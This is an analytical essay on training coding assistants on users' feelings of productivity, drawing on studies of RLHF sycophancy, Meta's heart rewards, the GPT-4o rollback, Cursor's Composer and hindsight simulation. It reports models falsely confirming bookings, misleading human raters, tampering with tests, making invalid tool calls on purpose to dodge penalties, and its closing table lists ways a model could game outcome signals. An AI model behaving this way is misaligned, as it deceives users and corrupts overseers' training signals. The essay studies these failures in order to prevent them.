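Even less is public about how GitHub used acceptances in Copilot's early years. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain cite a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that Copilot used a small statistical model to score each opportunity for a suggestion and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. They guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance, but they don't know what GitHub trained the model to predict.

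Companies have confirmed that they train on user reactions, including thumbs-up clicks at OpenAI and hearts at Meta, but it is harder to find out how much those reactions affect the models. Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments and runs automatic evaluations before each release. Either practice might limit the harm from mistaken feedback. Cursor hasn't published how heavily it weights user reactions relative to its other training signals, so outsiders can't calculate how much a given error in those reactions would change the model.

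## What happens when a model is trained on the feeling

Outsiders who don't know a company's reward formula can still work out when training on users' mistaken reactions would make an assistant worse at saving people time, and when it would only make the assistant improve less than it could have.

### When a better-rated model saves less time

Let R be the number of minutes a response really saves a developer, and B the error in the developer's impression. The felt saving is then:

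F = R + B

Suppose a reward model learns F perfectly. An error shared by all responses to a request cancels out, so B matters only in how it varies from one response to another.

In theory, preference training multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(F/β), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. As before, β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is 20 minutes and one response feels 20 minutes better than another, training multiplies the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by 2.7.

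With a large β the model moves only a little, and the average real saving changes by about:

Cov(R, F) / β

The covariance, Cov(R, F), is positive if responses that save more time also tend to feel more helpful, and negative if they tend to feel less helpful. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove this relationship for any measurable trait of a response in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, though the paper is about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong.

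Because F is the sum of R and B, the covariance has two parts:

Cov(R, F) = Var(R) + Cov(R, B)

Var(R) is the square of R's standard deviation. It can't be negative, so light training on F lowers real savings only if B runs against R strongly enough to outweigh it. If ρ is the correlation between R and B, and SD stands for standard deviation, the condition is:

ρ · SD(B) < −SD(R)

Real savings can fall only if the errors vary more between responses than the real savings do, because a correlation can't go below −1. If the errors vary twice as much, real savings fall only when the correlation between the two is below −0.5.

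### Choosing the best of 16

A simpler way to optimize is to have the model write several responses and keep the one with the highest rating. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. When R and B are also normally distributed, the average real gain is 1.766 · Cov(R, F) / SD(F). The table shows four invented cases in which real savings have a standard deviation of 10 minutes.

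| Errors in the feeling | Felt gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 minutes | 17.7 minutes |
| SD of 10 minutes, unrelated to real savings | 25.0 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| SD of 20 minutes, unrelated to real savings | 39.5 minutes | 7.9 minutes |
| SD of 20 minutes, correlation of −0.8 with real savings | 23.7 minutes | −7.9 minutes |

In the second case, F has a variance of 100 + 100 = 200 and a standard deviation of 14.1, so the felt gain is 1.766 × 14.1, or 25 minutes. R and B contribute equally to the variance, so half of the felt gain is real. In the last case, Cov(R, B) is −0.8 × 10 × 20 = −160. Adding the variance of R, which is 100, gives a covariance of −60 between R and F. F has a standard deviation of 13.4, and the chosen response leaves the developer 7.9 minutes worse off than an average one would.

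Unrelated errors never make the real gain negative, however large they are, but they waste part of the possible improvement and widen the perception–outcome gap. In the second case, the assistant gets 12.5 minutes better but feels 25 minutes better. A growing gap therefore doesn't prove that training has done harm. Ratings can't show whether it has, either, because the felt gains in the second and fourth cases are almost the same.

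Researchers could distinguish these cases by measuring how often people choose the response that really saves more time. If the distributions are normal, people would choose correctly 75% of the time in the second case and about 35% in the last. Real savings fall only if people choose correctly less than half the time. In Balepur, Shu and colleagues' experiment with AI-written plans, people preferred the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time. Training on those choices should still help a little unless the true figure is below 50%.

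The last case requires some feature of the responses that both earns undeserved credit and wastes time. A confident explanation attached to unchanged code earns the credit but may not waste any time. A patch that catches every error and continues without reporting them could do both. The program that reads dates would seem to work, and weeks later someone would spend an afternoon finding out why some records are missing. Code that looks complete but duplicates functions elsewhere in the project could have the same effect, as could a response that guesses what the developer wanted instead of asking. These candidates are plausible, but it is an open question whether they outweigh the variation in real savings.

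Light training on felt productivity can also raise real productivity even when heavier training lowers it. Suppose half of a model's responses save 10 minutes, 49% save 20, and developers judge all of these correctly. The remaining 1% feel as if they save 40 minutes but actually lose 20. The average response saves 14.6 minutes. Keeping the best-rated of four raises the real saving to 17.8 minutes, because the choice is usually between the two kinds that developers judge correctly. With the best of 16, the saving falls to 14.1 minutes, and with the best of 100, developers lose 5.4 minutes because the misleading kind is now chosen most of the time. The felt saving rises throughout. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that a few responses with extremely high scores can reverse the effect of training as it gets stronger.

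### Reward models that favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested the covariance condition on sycophancy, and the results supported it. For each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score.

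They next had a model write several replies of its own to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the model wrote more candidates, the share of selected replies that agreed with the user's mistake rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. So one reward model can improve behavior on some requests and worsen it on others. If the same is true of time savings, an assistant trained on users' reactions might get better at fixing crashes, which developers notice, and worse at designing code that others have to maintain.

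Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but didn't test, that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own requests, because people favor answers that match their own beliefs. This would matter for coding assistants, since a developer who clicks thumbs-up is always rating an answer to their own request, while a paid annotator often isn't.

### Two experiments from 2024

Two earlier experiments showed what models can learn when the people judging them miss failures. Both used small models that are now far out of date, so the experiments are better evidence of how this happens than of how often it happens today.

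Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an assistant on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Each round made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. In one of the four settings, a booking service, the booking tool always failed. The simulated user saw only the assistant's messages and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

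A false confirmation is an extreme version of the last case in the table, because it feels like a finished job and leaves the user worse off than an error message would. A coding agent that can't get a program to build would have a similar incentive to report success if the developer reads only its summary. But the developer can check the report by trying to build the program, while the simulated travelers had no way to check the confirmation.

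The obvious safeguards were only partly effective. When a second AI model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but steered more users away from booking at all. In a therapy-like setting, adding ordinary safety examples made little difference, even when they made up 75% of the data. The assistant in that setting also learned to encourage harmful behavior only in users who would reward it, even though they were just 2% of users. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

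The experiment involved no real users, and Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems. They concede that some of the simulated feedback is unrealistic, but argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users would respond similarly. That is a reasonable argument that a risk exists, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is in programming, where compiling the code often tests the user's impression within seconds.

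Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on question answering and programming puzzles, then asked people to judge within a few minutes whether the outputs were correct. After training, people approved the models' work more often, but the models were barely more accurate, and people had become worse at recognizing wrong answers. In the programming task, raters could run the code and write tests for it, so being able to test a program doesn't always prevent raters from being misled.

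The programming result is only indirect evidence about human approval. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train on, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. They chose this stand-in because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The result is therefore as much a warning about weak tests as about human approval. When they rewarded full correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often.

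In both experiments, people judged success, not time saved. The findings are still relevant to realized productivity because a user who believes a wrong program is right usually loses time later, but neither experiment measured how much.

### Hearts at Meta

Since then, two companies have described what happened when they trained deployed chatbots on users' reactions. Han and colleagues give the more detailed account, which covers the reward model that predicted whether a Meta AI user would put a heart on a message.

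They chose hearts partly because they hoped hearts reflected lasting satisfaction. If a new user's share of messages with hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up clicks, the figure was 5%. This is only a correlation, and people who give hearts may be more likely to return anyway. But the reward model predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

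Meta then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the training gave to hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million requests from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts, compared with no weight | Helpfulness score, compared with no weight | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
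| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% more | 4% lower | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% more | 16% lower | 2.8% |

The training increased hearts by 28%, as intended, but that amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. It also noticeably lowered the chatbot's helpfulness score across all its conversations, and its safety scores fell too. Meta's researchers preferred the version with the smaller weight.

The growing number of goodbyes shows how a model can learn from a coincidence in the feedback. Users often gave a heart as they left a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The model with the largest weight on hearts began saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished, in some cases in every reply. Both heart-trained versions also ended about half as many replies with a question. Many of those questions were stock phrases like "How can I help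 you further?", so losing them may have done no harm. In a coding assistant, the same tendency could remove questions that prevent hours of wasted work.

Han and colleagues report that hearts and helpfulness were generally positively correlated, so the covariance condition would predict that training a chatbot on hearts makes it more helpful. Yet the chatbot trained on hearts scored lower on helpfulness than one Meta had trained directly on helpfulness. They suggest that a model can change only so much in training, and the change that went toward earning hearts was no longer available for raising helpfulness. Training on a feeling that is loosely related to real benefit can improve a model when no better signal is available, but can still do harm when it replaces a better one.

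The helpfulness score predicts which replies paid annotators would prefer, so the study compares two kinds of human judgment and does not measure what users accomplished. The largest gains in hearts came from role-playing, relationship support and casual chat, where "minutes saved" would mean little.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It adds that the new signal probably contributed to the shift toward flattery because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

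This was OpenAI's early assessment, and the company published no experiment that removed the thumbs signal while keeping the other changes. The episode therefore doesn't show how much of the flattery came from that signal. People sometimes blame thumbs-up data alone, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the model's sycophancy. Automatic evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the positive results despite the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial, which was based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and preferences, couldn't be an independent check on a model trained partly on the same kind of ratings,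 because whatever misleads users into giving a good rating during training also misleads them in the trial.

User feedback did help reveal the problem, however. OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days after the release, and by then it was clear that something was wrong. It started restoring the previous version on 28 April, four days after the rollout began. Flattery is easy to notice once many people see it and discuss it. But code that takes a little longer to debug may never lead to a public complaint, and a developer who spends an extra hour on it next month may not connect the delay with the assistant.

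### Coding assistants trained on reactions

The evidence from programming is more favorable to user feedback. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team trained a coding agent to repeat the stretches of work that engineers had approved and avoid those they had rejected. The agent solved 59.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs with automatic tests. An agent trained to imitate the same conversations, regardless of the engineers' reactions, solved 54.2%. On the company's internal benchmark of software tasks, the rate rose from 14.8% to 28.1%.

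The engineers' reactions must therefore have tended to favor working code, at least on tasks like these. One reason may be that rejections far outnumbered approvals, and people usually reject work because they saw something go wrong.

The rejected work was also useful. When the Qwen Team gave it slightly less weight in imitation training, the average score on three benchmarks rose from 41.8% to 44.4%, but when they ignored it completely, the score fell to 37.2%. A company that kept only the sessions its users liked could lose much of what a model could learn from the rest.

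An AI judge also rated how the agent behaved on tasks it failed to solve. The feedback-trained agent scored 34.5% better on efficiency and 26.5% better on communication. Clearer communication saves time if it helps the developer see what went wrong, but it could also make a failed attempt easier to accept. The scores don't distinguish between these effects, and the Qwen Team didn't time any developers working with the new agent.

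Cursor's Composer is a closer example of a model trained on felt productivity, because the company trains it on the reactions of working developers. After one round of this training, users kept slightly more of its edits and complained slightly less. Jackson and colleagues report that the new version also responded 10.3% faster, so some of the improvement in users' reactions may have come from shorter waits rather than better code.

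Composer also learned to avoid penalties without helping the user. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as the one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail, so that the failure wouldn't be penalized. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

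Both tricks exploited the way Cursor turned developers' reactions into numbers, not the developers' misjudgment. The second is still a reason to be cautious about predicting which habits this kind of training will produce. Under Cursor's reward, Composer asked too many questions, even though one might expect a response with a question in it to lose out to one that delivers finished code. Meta's chatbot did ask fewer questions, which fits that expectation.

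Other companies keep users' reactions out of the reward. In Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), an AI grader provides the reward for suggesting edits. The company uses reactions only to test the finished model, by measuring acceptances, dismissals and how much code users keep. This limits the damage from mistaken reactions, though they still partly determine which version the company releases. The grader may also overrate code that merely looks right.

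Microsoft's tests illustrate how much such measures depend on the interface. Users may dismiss fewer suggestions because the suggestions are better or only because the editor shows fewer of them. With the model unchanged, users dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions when the editor stopped showing ones they had already ignored. In another comparison, a new model with an adapted editor led to 10.1% fewer dismissals per user, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The estimated effects on how much accepted code users kept were slightly negative, though they could also be due to chance.

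### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trained a coding assistant on how productive its users felt and then timed people working with it. The claim that such training makes developers slower is therefore an inference from the covariance argument, evidence that people sometimes prefer less helpful responses, and side effects in chatbots that do other jobs.

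Two studies outside programming come close to testing this. *CollabBench* (2026) had 15 people do simulated household tasks with three versions of a small Qwen model: the original, one trained to collaborate, and one whose training also rewarded emotional qualities. Both trained versions needed fewer steps than the original. The emotional reward made people rate the model as more helpful, trustworthy and empathetic, but it didn't change the number of steps much. Participants described the version trained only to collaborate as efficient but cold.

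The extra reward raised B and left R about the same. This is the clearest demonstration that training can increase felt help alone, and it did so with no apparent loss of efficiency. However, fifteen people are far too few to rule out a modest loss, and steps in a simulated household are a very different measure from hours spent in a codebase.

*CollabLLM* (2025) found that a model can be both more satisfying and faster to work with. In the study, 201 online workers wrote documents with AI help. Those who had the specially trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those with ordinarily trained ones. The researchers had trained it by simulating how each conversation might continue and rewarding replies that led to a good result several turns later, rather than replies that made a good immediate impression on users. The study therefore leaves open what happens when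 a model is trained only on how much users like it.

Researchers could close the gap for programming by training two copies of a coding model, one on immediate ratings and the other on tests and measured working time, and assigning them to developers at random. They would need to record both the time to the first working version and the time spent on later repairs. They could also assign some developers a third copy with no further training, to see whether training on ratings made the model worse than before or only worse than it could have been.

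### What might limit the harm

Tests are the strongest reason to expect a small effect. If a company adds a test score T to the felt saving F, the effect of light training on real savings R depends on Cov(R, T) + Cov(R, F). Suppose the ratings have a covariance of −60 with real savings, as in the last case of the table, and the tests have a covariance of +100. The total is +40, so the model still improves, though less than it would from the tests alone. If the company doubled the weight on the ratings, the total would be −20 and the model would get worse. This is a simplified version of what OpenAI thinks went wrong with GPT-4o, where new signals weakened the influence of the one that had kept the model's behavior in check.

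Tests check only what they cover, and a model can learn to cheat on them too. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team found agents looking up the published solution or tampering with the tests. Better screening of tasks and monitoring of the agents' behavior cut the share of tasks solved by cheating from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The team could find this problem and largely fix it, but a mistaken impression of productivity is harder to correct because it leaves no evidence like a tampered file.

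Tests also remove the patches that don't work. The remaining patches differ less in how much time they save, so a bad choice wastes less time, but it also takes a smaller error in people's impressions to change which patch they choose.

When a company knows which feature earns undeserved credit, it can subtract that credit from the reward. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps training from making a model more sycophantic. A similar penalty could apply to unnecessary code. But the company would need to detect the feature reliably, and training for a higher reward may lead the model to produce versions of it that the detector misses.

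Users who feel let down might also correct the error by giving lower ratings afterward. Jackson and colleagues argue that this makes cheating harder in real use than in simulated training, because "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". They add that if a reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model. That is true by definition, but it doesn't establish that the reward captures what users want.

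How well a user's disappointment corrects the training depends on what the user learns from it. Suppose a developer discovers on Thursday that Monday's patch lost some of the dates, and then trusts every patch a little less. Later ratings would all fall by about the same amount. Comparisons between patches wouldn't change, so the training would still favor patches like Monday's. In a system that learns from whether users accept each suggestion, such as Cursor's autocomplete model, general distrust would at least make the model offer fewer suggestions.

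The correction works in comparisons only if the developer learns what was wrong with that kind of patch and rates the next patch with the same flaw lower. For example, they might learn that code which swallows errors tends to fail later. Experienced developers do learn such things, but they learn fastest from failures that come soon and have an obvious cause, which tests and angry replies already catch.

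## Asking for feedback after the outcome is known

If a developer gives a patch a thumbs-up on Monday and discovers on Thursday that it lost some of the dates, the thumbs-up is still in the training data. One fix is to have a human rate the patch only after its consequences are known. This is called hindsight feedback, while immediate feedback comes at the end of the interaction.

Waiting for real consequences takes time, and it would be wrong for a company to let people act on bad advice just to record their reactions. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences, using a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). They tested it on advice to customers, not on code. *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) describes an unrelated method with a similar name, which trains a model on earlier answers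 labeled good or bad and uses no information about what happened afterward.

### How hindsight simulation works

In RLHS, a user talks to the assistant, for example about which of three televisions to buy, and then makes a decision. A world model, a language model that predicts consequences, determines whether the chosen television has the feature the user needed. A person or another language model judges the assistant only after this step. Training on those judgments proceeds as usual.

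Liang and colleagues explain the benefit by distinguishing two values. The foresight value is the benefit the user expects at the end of the conversation. The hindsight value is the benefit the world model expects the user to get. In simplified notation:

foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here s is the state of the world, including what the televisions can really do, and z is the user's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the benefit to a user who acts on z when the world is in state s. b(s | z) is the probability the user assigns to s, and P(s | w) is the probability the world model assigns to s given information w, which excludes the conversation.

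The user's state of mind affects both values, because it determines what the user buys. It also determines the probabilities used to calculate the foresight value, so an assistant can raise that value just by making the user more optimistic. The assistant can raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to a better decision.

In one of the test conversations, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. One television had 8K and cost $1,438. Another cost $1,010, but the assistant had no information about its resolution. Buying a television without 8K scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Buying one with 8K scores the lowest price of any 8K television divided by the price paid. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the cheaper television has 8K, and that the customer believes whatever the assistant says.

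| Assistant's reply | Customer buys | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The $1,010 television has 8K" | The $1,010 television | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| "Its resolution isn't listed" | The $1,438 television | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The honest reply scores slightly below 1 because of the 20% chance that the customer could have paid less. Hindsight feedback strongly favors this reply, whereas immediate feedback favors the false claim. The world model's 20% estimate may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on what the assistant says, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

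### Results with simulated customers

Liang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which are much less capable than today's assistants. The larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer, predicted the consequences and chose between the assistants of two competing shops. The training data included 10,000 of these choices from each of the three settings (shopping, restaurant recommendations and online course advice).

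Training Llama-2-7B as a shopping assistant with reinforcement learning on immediate feedback raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 but lowered true utility to −0.71, meaning customers would have been better off buying nothing. Training with hindsight feedback raised both measures, satisfaction to 0.41 and utility to 0.18. The results for restaurants and courses followed the same pattern.

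Hindsight feedback still helped when Llama-2-7B predicted the consequences, with utility reaching 0.12. This supports the argument that a world model can make mistakes without giving the assistant an incentive to mislead. However, the prediction task was easy, since it only involved whether one product had one feature.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined how training on immediate feedback changed what the shopping assistants claimed. Before training, Llama-3-8B claimed that a product had the desired feature in 20.9% of cases where it had no information about the feature, and in 11.8% of cases where its information showed the feature was missing. After training, the figures were 84.5% and 67.9%. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that training had changed its claims much more than its estimates of what was true. A coding assistant makes the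 same kind of claim when it says its patch handles every date format without having checked.

### Results with people

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people try shopping assistants based on Llama-3-8B. Each person had a requirement to meet, asked about features and prices, received prewritten replies from one of the two trained models, and decided whether to buy. They rated the assistant from 1 to 5. After buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

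| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the assistants by their first ratings would have found them about equal. Those ratings were related to true utility for the assistant trained on hindsight feedback, but not measurably for the one trained on quick ratings. So how well quick ratings track true utility depends partly on the model being rated, and training on them can remove the relationship to utility that made them useful.

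The differences are large, but they come from only ten shopping scenarios. The participants didn't try the original model, so the evidence that immediate feedback made the assistant worse than before comes from the simulations. Nobody spent their own money or had to keep the television, and each decision had a single, clear requirement.

Training only on shopping tasks carried over somewhat to other tasks. On a set of tests for invented facts, average accuracy was 0.44 for the original Llama-3-8B, 0.50 after hindsight training and 0.43 after training on immediate feedback. On a different benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell if an answer contains invented facts, the question-answering scores were 0.57, 0.58 and 0.50, in the same order. Hindsight training helped there mainly by avoiding the drop seen with immediate feedback. These benchmarks, along with others for flattery and privacy,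 don't measure whether a model writes better code.

### Simulated judges and real users

Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against people in ten scenarios, with 30 people in each. Its shop preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and a judge that agreed with the majority only 80% of the time would still have about an 11% chance of matching all ten.

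Later comparisons in customer service are less encouraging. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users and found that the simulated users were too cooperative, rarely got frustrated and gave more generous feedback. If a judge were equally generous to every assistant, the generosity would cancel out when it compared two of them. A judge that never gets frustrated is a bigger problem, because it won't penalize the more frustrating assistant.

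Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model simulated the customer. Tests with simulated customers overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that developers who train assistants on simulated users still mostly use role-playing language models, despite growing evidence that such models imitate people poorly.

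In the shopping experiment, real people made better decisions with an assistant trained entirely on simulated judgments, which answers part of this criticism. Simulating judgments of code would be harder, because the simulator would have to predict what a colleague will object to and which bugs will matter.

### Rating the date patch twice

Suppose the developer with the date program could get one of two responses. Response A is a patch and a confident summary, but the patch silently skips any date it can't read. Response B first asks which date formats the files contain, then supplies a patch that reads them all. Fixing the bug by hand would take 40 minutes.

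| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the day | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Review and repairs over the next week | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Apparent saving on the day | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Actual saving after a week | −30 minutes | 15 minutes |

The developer initially prefers A. A week later, a colleague has complained about the skipped dates and a user has reported missing records, so the developer would favor B in a second rating. Hindsight feedback can fix this kind of error, where one response looks better because its problems appear later. In terms of the covariance condition, the second rating removes an error that was negatively correlated with real savings.

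In practice the developer uses only one of the responses, so a real follow-up gives a second rating for only A or only B. To get one for each, the company could simulate the outcomes. It could run the two patches on the same unusual dates, have a language model review each one, and show the results to the developer or a paid judge before asking which response was better. It could use real reviews and bug reports to check whether the simulated ones were realistic.

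However, the theoretical argument is weaker for code than for shopping. A television's resolution doesn't depend on what the assistant says about it, so the world model can ignore the conversation. With code, the assistant writes the patch whose consequences the world model must predict. If the world model reads the code, reassuring comments or neat formatting could mislead it as they mislead a person. Hiding the assistant's explanation and running the code would reduce this risk, but a simulated reviewer would still have to judge how easy the code is to maintain.

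The closest experiment in programming comes from *CollabLLM*, which also trained models on simulated conversations about code. In one example, a user asked for a function to split a text file into words. One response gave complete code based on several unstated assumptions, and another asked about the user's requirements. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the complete code, but the reward based on the simulated conversation was higher for the question, which led to a correct solution.

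On a set of such coding problems, the original model's final code passed 9.3% of the time, compared with 11.7% to 14.0% for the trained versions. The study compared immediate and forward-looking rewards only on document editing, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement in code came from the forward-looking rewards. The simulation also stops when the conversation ends, before any review or bug report.

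The same simulations could help users before they accept a patch. *From Control to Foresight* (He et al., 2026) proposes showing people the likely consequences of an agent's next step when the agent asks for approval. If the predictions were accurate, even immediate feedback would be better informed.

### What the user still can't see

The second rating corrects the developer's impression of how long the work took with AI, including the repairs, but it doesn't show how long the work would have taken without that response. If the developer believes that fixing the bug by hand would have taken 90 minutes, but it would really have taken 40, then even after a week response B seems to have saved 65 minutes instead of 15.

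That mistake cancels out in a comparison between A and B if the developer imagines 90 minutes in both cases, but not if the response itself changes the estimate. For example, a long explanation might make a simple bug look difficult and so earn the assistant that wrote it credit for solving a hard problem, and nothing that happens during the following week would correct this.

Liang and colleagues found a similar failure in their own method. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two dishwashers had them, one for $770 and one for $950. The assistant trained on hindsight feedback said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and the racks were adjustable, so the customer had no sign that anything was wrong. During training, customers had seen how their own purchase turned out but not what else they could have bought. Similarly, a developer whose patch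 works can't tell from the outcome whether another response would have led to an equally good patch in half the time.

METR's early-2025 trial suggests that delaying the question isn't enough. Most of the developers' work had been through review by the time they gave their overall estimates, and they still overrated AI's help. They had seen how the tasks turned out, but not how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) makes the related point that researchers can assess an interaction's effect on a person's skills and judgment only by comparing it with some alternative course of events, and after a stated length of time.

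### Asking real users again

A company could skip the simulation and ask users again a week later. In a 2024 version of their paper, Liang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that delaying feedback helps by itself. But it is difficult to get enough informative answers.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) reached about 95% of their 2,302 participants again after two to three weeks, but those participants came from an online research panel. Ordinary users are much harder to reach. Users of the coding agent OpenHands, for example, rated only about 5% of their interactions. Developers whose patch broke may also be more likely to answer a follow-up than those who have forgotten about theirs, which would make noticeable failures look worse than quiet ones.

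The study also shows that a later rating can mislead without a comparison group. Most participants had discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and 75.6% of them said at follow-up that they had taken its advice. Those who had taken it rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The difference was the same in a control group who had only chatted about hobbies, so it isn't good evidence that the personal advice worked. The personal advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over the hobby conversations. Luettgau and colleagues add that people may have misremembered whether they followed the advice, or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

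Users cannot know how they would have felt after using a different version of a chatbot, but random assignment makes it possible to compare group averages. Participants randomly assigned a chatbot with access to their personal details reported slightly higher well-being at follow-up than those whose chatbot had no such access. A company could likewise randomly assign users one of two versions of a coding assistant and ask them about the same kinds of task a week later. The effect on well-being was tiny, though, so the company would need many answers to detect a difference of that size, and far more to learn about individual responses.

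A month-long experiment with real users also shows why it can help to ask for feedback again later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a chatbot that sought a relationship with its users improved their mood during conversations by 2.5 percentage points more than one that avoided doing so. This advantage shrank with repeated use, and the relationship-seeking chatbot brought no lasting improvement in well-being. Ratings taken after the first few conversations would have favored it even though it had no greater long-term benefit.

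For code, a company could help developers remember accurately by showing them the original request, the patch and any later bug reports with each question. It might ask only a small, paid group and use their answers to correct the reward model's scores for everyone else. The company could also collect some of this information automatically, such as whether someone later removed the code.

### How long to wait

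A week may be too short a wait before asking for feedback. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a judge can miss by seeing only N steps of the consequences. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the unseen consequences account for at most γ^(N+1) of the total possible range. With daily steps and a γ of 0.99, the limit is 92% after a week. This is a worst case, and the actual share may be lower because many bugs appear in the first few days, but code that is hard to maintain can slow down work for years.

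Training on outcomes can also teach a model to make the outcomes look good, whatever the delay. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a model write tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass. They propose rewarding each step according to how useful an overseer expects it to be, without looking at the real outcome. They acknowledge that this return to foresight doesn't stop a model from flattering the overseer. They also don't recommend it for today's systems, because it may prevent a model from learning good strategies that people don't yet understand.

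Neither approach is safe by itself, since a persuasive answer can distort a forecast and a model can learn to hide bad results. If the company always asks after seven days, a patch whose errors stay hidden until the eighth day gets a good second rating. Varying the delay, and sometimes asking months later, would make the timing harder to exploit, though developers would remember less by then.

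## Rewarding what happens to the work afterwards

A company doesn't have to ask developers how a patch turned out if it can see what happened to the code. When the patch for reading dates skips some records, the project's history may later show a rewritten function, a bug report or a commit that undoes the patch. A training signal based on such events doesn't depend on anyone's memory or willingness to answer a survey. But the events are still proxies for how much time a response saved, and all of them can happen for unrelated reasons.

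### Six signals and their weaknesses

| Signal | How to trace it to a response | What delays or confounds it | How a model could improve it without helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code still present after days or weeks | Label each inserted line with the response that produced it | Active projects rewrite good code, while abandoned ones keep everything | Write more lines, or code so tangled that nobody dares remove it |
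| Merge without rework | Link the pull request to the sessions behind it | Reviewers differ in strictness, and some barely look | Make only small, safe changes and describe them persuasively |
| Reverts | Find the commit that the revert undoes | Reverts are rare, and some only reflect a change of plan | Spread a change over many files so that undoing it is difficult |
| Bugs | Find the response that last changed the faulty lines | Bugs can take months to appear, and heavily used code attracts more reports | Hide errors instead of reporting them |
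| Review time | Measure the time reviewers spend on the linked pull request | Reviewers get busy, and large changes take longer to read | Make the code look so routine that reviewers skim it |
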